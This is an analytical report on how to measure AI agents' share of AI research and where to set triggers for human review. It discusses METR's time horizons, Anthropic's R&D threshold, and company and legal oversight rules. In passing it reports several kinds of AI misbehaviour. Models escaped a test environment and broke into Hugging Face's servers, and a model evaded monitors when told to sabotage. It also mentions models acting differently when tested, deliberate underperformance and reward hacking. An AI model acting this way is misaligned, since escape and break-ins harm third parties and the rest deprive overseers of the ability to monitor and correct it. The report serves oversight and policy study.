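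Some of the overestimate comes from the human testers, because METR concedes that its contractors probably take longer than someone who already knows the project, which makes tasks look longer and horizons higher. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the testers are also few and unrepresentative. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to how capable they are now.

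### Rating the work instead of the agent

Benchmarks can't measure the share of a company's AI research that agents do, so Chan and colleagues propose collecting data on the work itself, including how the company divides its spending between people and computing.

Anthropic has tried a version of this. In September 2026 it published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

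- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Anthropic gathers records of its research and engineering work, including Slack messages, and has its own models rate how much of the work AI did. In August, the models rated 26% of the work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. They rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

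The obvious weakness is that Claude is rating work it helped to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, along with the lack of a standard method. Even unintentional errors could skew the result, because the line between AL3 ("large parts under close direction") and AL4 ("most of it under supervision") is blurry, and most of the work falls into one of these two levels. Suppose they cover 90% of the work, and the rater wrongly rates one in ten AL3 items as AL4. A measured 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%.

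An error like that can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, provided the rater used the same standard in both months. A new model that gives the same records higher ratings could produce a rise by itself. The easiest check would be to have people from outside the company rate a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor measures like this one. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside validation.

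AL5 would come too late as a trigger for human review, because an agent at AL5 by definition already puts its own work into use without a person, which the scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out. A limit on the share of work at AL4 would give some warning, though perhaps not much. That share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a company that checked twice a year could have found almost nothing at one check and a quarter at the next.

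### How a test can understate ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. If testers do it badly, a capable agent looks weak. The agent may reach its text limit before it finishes, or the scaffold may lack a tool that any serious user would add. METR tries to catch such problems on its practice set and afterwards checks whether the text limit was high enough, but a developer in a hurry may skip both steps.

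Even a careful test measures only the best agent that the testers could build at the time. A better scaffold can raise the agent's capabilities above the measured level a month later, so testers should repeat the test after a large change to the scaffold.

METR can't test every model. Its table covers public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. For a time, the table had no entry for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected published time horizons. A rule tied to METR's figures would have to specify what happens when a figure is missing and whether a correction can cancel or trigger a review.

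A harder problem is that, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and behave better when they are. This mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave. But a capable model might also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which would undermine the threshold itself. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. It is also exploring ways to detect from a model's reasoning or internal activity that it suspects a test, as well as more realistic simulations, though it isn't yet clear whether simulations can be made realistic enough.

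Reward hacking and tasks that are tidier than real work make the score too high. These errors can't be assumed to cancel out the ones that make it too low, because nobody knows the size of either. For a safety rule, a score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake.

### What thirty failures prove

Suppose an agent tries to break into a test system 30 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success per attempt is q, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − q)^30. Setting that equal to 5% gives

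q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. If a company ran 1,000 copies of the agent and each made one attempt, about 95 could succeed. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n attempts rules out rates above about 3/n, so it takes about 300 straight failures to rule out rates above 1%. Six straight failures, the number METR would see on a single task, rule out only rates above 39%.

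Partial success is hard to interpret too. Anthropic's first policy set its threshold at 50% success on a list of tasks. An agent that succeeds 11 times in 30 scores 37%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 54%, so its true success rate could be above the threshold.

More attempts narrow these ranges, and the extra computing power is worth using to avoid missing a danger. But all these calculations are valid only if the agent is trying and each attempt resembles real use. If the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, the agent will fail whether it makes 30 attempts or 300, and the extra attempts will make the company more confident in a wrong answer.

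### Where to put the trigger

A test can go wrong in two ways that matter for the rule. It can miss an agent that has crossed the dangerous level, or it can raise a false alarm over one that hasn't. Let M be the expected harm when a dangerous agent goes without review, less the cost of the review itself, and let F be the cost of reviewing an agent that turns out to be below the level. If p is the probability that the agent is over the level, skipping the review costs pM on average, and holding it wastes (1 − p)F. Review is the better choice when

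pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If an unnecessary review and a missed one cost the same, people should review an agent once it is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If an unnecessary review costs $1 million in delay and a missed one does $99 million of harm, they should review the agent once the probability that it is over the threshold reaches 1%.

The trigger should be below the dangerous level, because an agent that measures exactly at that level has about an even chance of being over it. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, review should begin when that chance reaches 1%. The noisier the test, the lower the trigger must be. METR's 95% intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is ln 2/1.96, or about 0.354. The 1% point is 2.33 standard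 deviations below the dangerous level, which is a factor of e^(2.33 × 0.354), or about 2.3. Review should therefore begin when the measured horizon reaches the dangerous level divided by 2.3. With an interval as wide as the one for Mythos Preview, the divisor is about 3.

Agents also improve between tests. Suppose a company tests its best agent every three months and needs two weeks to get the result. If an agent scores just under the trigger, the company could develop better ones for three and a half months before the next result arrives. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow in that time by a factor of 2^(3.5/3.6), or almost 2. Better scaffolds and imperfect elicitation require a further allowance. Nobody has a good figure for it, but a factor of 1.5 can serve as an illustration.

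Multiplying the three factors gives 2.3 × 2 × 1.5, or nearly 7. If the company considers a horizon of 40 hours dangerous, review should begin at about 6 hours. Testing every month instead of every three cuts the growth factor to about 1.3, so the trigger can rise to about 9 hours. More frequent testing therefore benefits the developer, because fewer harmless agents trigger a review.

The margin depends on how fast time horizons grow, which can change. In March 2025, METR estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months, though it noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. Horizons now double about twice as fast, so a company that still used the seven-month figure would set its trigger at a horizon of about 8 hours, and the review would come too late.

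Repeating a test also gives the company another chance to catch what it missed. If each test has a 30% chance of overlooking a crossing, and the errors are independent, three tests will all overlook it less than 3% of the time. But three tests with the same poor scaffold are likely to fail in the same way, so it would be better to change the scaffold, tasks, and testers each time.

The formula also shows why a developer shouldn't choose its own margin unsupervised. The developer bears all the harm from a false alarm, in staff time and delayed products, but strangers may bear most of the harm from a miss. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer's share is only nine times as much, the developer benefits from waiting until the probability that the agent has crossed the threshold reaches 10%. Its margin for measurement error then shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to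 about 1.6.

An automated search produces too many candidates to test each one this thoroughly. At 1,000 runs per candidate, the company in the earlier example would need two million runs a day to test its 2,000 candidates, so it would have to use a quick screening test instead. Suppose 20 of the day's candidates are over the trigger, and the screen catches nine in ten of those but also flags 2% of the rest. The four reviewers would receive about 58 candidates a day, 40 of them false alarms, and have 33 minutes for each. The screen would also miss two candidates that should have stopped for review, and these would go back into the search, where later generations could build on them.

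## Which company policies and laws require human review, and what sets it off?

A trigger is useful only if someone is required to act on it. Company policies give the most detail on what triggers a review and the least on what happens if nobody does one. Several laws carry fines but leave most of the reviewing to the companies.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. For self-improvement they are:

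- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The other is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

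The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier. Before deployment, each system goes through automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and judges whether the system has crossed a level and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group reviews the results even when the system is below both levels.

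The advisory group can only recommend, but OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who hold the veto are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. Any employee can report a skipped step, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's only specific duty is to tighten security. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest duty in any of the policies discussed here, but it could come late. The second sign of Critical capability is a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months", and OpenAI's example of that speed is a new model generation in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have produced about three generations before the second sign was complete.

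An agent that is a superhuman research scientist should appear sooner. But the post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines such an agent. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

According to OpenAI, its models had not reached even the High level by September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 41 real bugs from the company's research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the pass mark for High. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so a pass mark a few points above Astra's score would be within the margin of error.

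### What OpenAI did at a Critical level

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI reached a Critical level. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest public model at the time, as High. Experts quoted in Fortune disagreed about whether the break-in showed a Critical ability (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system.

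On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. It confirmed this on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and the largest training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The immediate reason for the pause was the break-in, which no capability test had predicted.

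OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. The review held up OpenAI's largest run for weeks, but the company was working out the required standard while the review was under way.

It is also unclear how many people were available to do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

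After the break-in, OpenAI added a much more concrete requirement. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, they watch every use that involves tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

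Under this rule, the model's capability determines whether monitoring is compulsory, and a person must review the agent's behaviour when the monitor flags it. If the reviewers are unsure, the default is to stop the agent. The rule's main weakness is that people review only what the monitor flags. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

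### Google and Microsoft

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. In April 2026 Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks. One group of levels covers both AI research and misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend.

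Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it can skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. For each critical level, it sets a lower alert threshold in case a model reaches the level before the next assessment. The alert threshold serves the same purpose as the safety margin calculated in the last section, but the framework gives no figure for it.

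When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, consulting outside experts "as needed". If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also means a company under pressure can respond to an alert by changing the threshold.

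When a model reaches the critical level for AI research, Google must judge, informed by a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google can continue developing the model without that judgment if security is adequate, whereas OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development. This difference is large if the concern is AI agents that build their successors, because those agents would be doing the further development.

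The policy can also miss changes to a model's scaffold. Google checks for a material increase in ability after a round of post-training, so a search that rewrites only the scaffold wouldn't trigger the check. Google partly compensates by testing each model with suitable scaffolds and trying to anticipate the systems people will build with it.

The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin. According to the review, the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

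Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, shows how much depends on that judgement. In the summary of its 217-page safety report, Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the thresholds, as thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google responded cautiously to this inconclusive result by giving the model first to a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders, but that response was its own choice.

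Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, mainly covers how models should behave. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Rules like these help a reviewer stop an agent, but they don't require human review. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

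### Europe: oversight by use

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), overseers must be able to intervene or press a "stop" button, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

That is a veto over individual actions, but Article 14 is mostly about what overseers must be able to do, and it rarely sets a point at which they must check the system. The main exception is identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Outside some police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

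Under the EU AI Act, a system's use triggers human review. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it falls under certain EU product-safety laws, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many won't be high-risk, however capable they are.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. From those dates, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

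Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risk once in use. Agents often have neither. An office agent that sorts email on Monday may be asked on Tuesday to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The agent is the same, so the employer may not notice that its legal duties have changed.

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models do depend on capability. The code of practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Developers who sign it must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and must keep assessing them after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, covers four risk areas, including loss of control.

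The developer carries out this review itself, usually with some outside evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office can then demand information, impose fines and, in serious cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. A developer doesn't need the office's approval to release a model.

### California and New York: making companies keep their promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they set capability thresholds and review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

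SB 53 goes further than Article 14 on internal use. The developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal risk, normally every three months. SB 53 does not give the office power to stop a model.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law therefore makes voluntary commitments legally binding, but each company still decides what to commit to.

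A company can also keep some promises out of the legal document. When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California may find it harder to enforce practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, including on internal use. But developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

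### Washington, Beijing and OpenAI's proposal

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, which companies can decline to join without breaking the law. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed safety commitments on 29 September 2026, according to the Slovene news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. Google also takes part in a voluntary process that gives the government access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

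China has guidance aimed more directly at agents. Its standards committee TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations, and is drafting a basic safety specification for agents. The country's internet regulator issued an opinion on agents in May 2026, which sets policy but is not a statute. A circuit breaker lets someone stop an agent, but does not determine when a person must check on it.

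OpenAI has proposed international technical standards that include human-oversight rules with triggers for immediate review. It doesn't want the standards to become a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to write them into law. The standards would help settle when a review begins, but a developer could ignore the result unless a government made it binding.

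### Approval that relaxes as an agent proves itself

Under Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, the need for human approval depends on the action rather than the agent's capability. A person should approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to control. Even a weak agent, for example, should get approval before deleting a database.

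The Singapore Consensus adds a way for these requirements to change. Its principle on human oversight says that because people can't approve every step of a long task, they should decide at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Operators can relax the approvals and give an agent more autonomy if it proves reliable.

Reducing review for agents with good records conflicts with a capability threshold, which requires more review as an agent improves. Both policies can be right, because a good record is evidence of how an agent tends to behave, while a threshold concerns what it is able to do. A company goes wrong if it takes a good record as proof that an agent couldn't do serious harm.

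A clean track record also justifies less trust than it seems to. Suppose a refund agent has had 300 refunds approved without a mistake. By the rule of thumb in the last section, this rules out an error rate above about 1%. At 500 refunds a day, the agent could still issue five bad ones. If the average refund is $40, the company might lose $200 a day, which could well be less than it pays people to check every refund.

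Suppose another agent can delete customer databases, and the company will accept one wrongful deletion in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 approvals without an error before relaxing the rule, which would take nearly 600 years at one deletion a week. Relaxing approval therefore makes sense for common, low-risk actions, but hardly ever for rare ones that could be disastrous.

An agent's track record also applies only to the version that earned it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent's memory and surroundings can change until it no longer behaves as it did when people approved it. They list agents that improve themselves as a separate, unsolved problem. If an automated search replaces the agent every night, each new agent starts without a record, and giving it the old agent's record would grant it trust it hasn't earned. Even an unchanged agent built its record while people were checking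 its actions, so that record may be weak evidence of how it behaves when they stop.

### One agent that every rule misses

| Rule | What sets off review | Who reviews | Can they stop it? | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Planned deployment; High and Critical levels add duties | Advisory group, then leadership | Leadership can | Internal investigation; perhaps a state fine |
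| Google's framework | First external release, or an alert threshold | Google, with outside experts as needed | Yes, except for further development | Perhaps a state fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use, from December 2027 | People assigned by the organisation using the system | Yes | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | A model powerful enough to pose systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer can; the AI Office can step in later | Fine or restrictions under the AI Act |
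| California's SB 53 | Release or extensive internal use of a frontier model | The developer | Only the developer can | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Singapore's guidance | A high-stakes, irreversible, unusual or user-chosen action | The organisation using the agent | Yes, that action | No penalty |

The European law on human oversight applies according to a system's intended purpose, while the company policies depend on its capabilities. California's law assigns duties based on the size of the model and the company, and requires the companies it covers to write their own thresholds.

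Rules based on how an agent is used can catch harms that capability thresholds miss. An agent that screens job applications might run on a small, cheap model well below any company's threshold and still reject thousands of people unfairly. Recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 someone must be able to override such an agent. An employer can also tell whether the rule applies without a month of tests, because it knows whether it is using the agent to hire.

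Article 14 would not apply to an agent that plans and runs training experiments inside OpenAI, even if the agent could build a better version of itself, because AI research isn't one of the EU's eight areas. The Preparedness Framework covers the agent if it substantially advances the frontier, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to assess the risks of using it internally. A rule based on use would have to list AI research to cover this agent, and would then also cover a student's homework project unless the rule included some measure of ability.

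The software company from the earlier example, whose search produces 2,000 candidate agents a day, falls outside all the binding rules. SB 53's duties don't apply because the company has never trained a frontier model. It rents one from a developer and changes only the scaffold. Writing ordinary business software is not a high-risk use in Europe. The developer's own policy covers the rented model, and the developer may have tested it with the best scaffolds available at the time. But OpenAI treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, and the company's search is designed to find scaffolds that do better.

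Singapore's guidance would still advise the company to have a person approve the agent's irreversible actions. That would protect a customer database from deletion, but it wouldn't require anyone to examine the design the search produced overnight.

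## What happened when Anthropic reached its own threshold?

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Eight days earlier, it had told them only that it might reach the threshold soon. By then the company had rewritten the threshold several times and found it increasingly hard to tell whether its models had reached it.

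### From a list of tasks to a judgement

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a list of tasks and a 50% pass mark. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer between its current models and the thresholds, because it thought no one could yet say how large the buffer should be. Its staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance.

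This was reasonable because fixed tests quickly go out of date. But outsiders can check a score against a pass mark much more easily than they can check an argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

The same update added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. A model crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher threshold applied to models that could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to describe the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

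On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had foreseen this problem when it launched Opus 4.5, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and found its evidence generally clear.

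This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can locate, because the company loses little by doing the required work early if it turns out to be wrong about the threshold. This works when the duty is to write a report, but few companies would halt development on the same reasoning.

### The definition in version 3.4

Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its commitment to meet its own safety standards regardless of what competitors did. The new version described the research threshold partly as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

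It revised the threshold again in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

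For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate of two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to speed up progress even more if it continues.

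In its July revision, Anthropic excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, and AI tools restored the old pace, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this exclusion because such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is defensible, but a laboratory in this position would have just as much trouble understanding its AI agents' work. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

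### Why 81 and not 18

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate would therefore produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

Doubling the output of researchers would achieve much less. Suppose they work only on algorithms, and their extra output packs two years of algorithmic gains into one. Algorithms then improve 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Computing power still triples, so the total gain is 27-fold. Measured in years of normal progress, that is

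ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5.

To reach an 81-fold gain while computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic gains in one year. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that experiments speed up as much as the researchers do.

### Two risk reports

The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) found that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

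A more important criticism was that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the work itself. Six months later, Anthropic reached its threshold through this kind of speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. By then customers had been using the model for months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had not asked the reviewers to comment on any specific redactions. The report nevertheless depended heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and the full survey.

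Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company again judged that the risk from automated research was low and that the threshold had not been met. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to miss improvements in the models. Webull reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

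The choice of measure matters a lot for Model 2, a model in the report that Anthropic kept for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, which Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put at about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and left out a range of general skills. If so, the index is least informative about the kind of model the threshold is meant to catch.

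METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the numbers behind the disagreement. Anthropic had written publicly that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private report that the factor was 1.97.

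Both statements are true, and 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Alongside this review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give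 it free use of their models.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

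Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, had finished training between July and October.

Staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, where those using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. The gap between 12 and 1.9 illustrates why Anthropic ruled out reading its threshold as a measure of productivity.

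METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 37% if the curve is centred on 1.9, and 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval.

The comparison with progress without AI is harder to satisfy. Suppose 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. Of the extra 0.9, AI then accounts for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18, so without AI the rate would have been 1.18 times the old one. The ratio of actual progress to progress without AI is

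1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6,

which is well short of a doubling. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, and a slow baseline makes any later acceleration look larger. On the other hand, it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further within a year, though it was not confident about this.

People who had read the same study reached different conclusions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy as responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

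A trigger with a safety margin would have avoided most of this argument. If the measurement is as noisy as METR's and missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the calculation from the section on testing puts the trigger at about 1.4. Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study came out.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's work. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second argument is serious, since a safety review shouldn't spread the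 methods that raised concern. But it applies most strongly to the most important evidence, so the public may always see the least when a company is near this threshold. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

### Who declared the threshold crossed

Anthropic made the declaration in the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner traced the wording through three versions:

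| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the later one is about where the company's research is heading, not about that model alone.

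There is a good argument for letting expectations count, because a company that waits for benchmark scores to show a change of pace will be late. Anthropic admits that this has happened to it before. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

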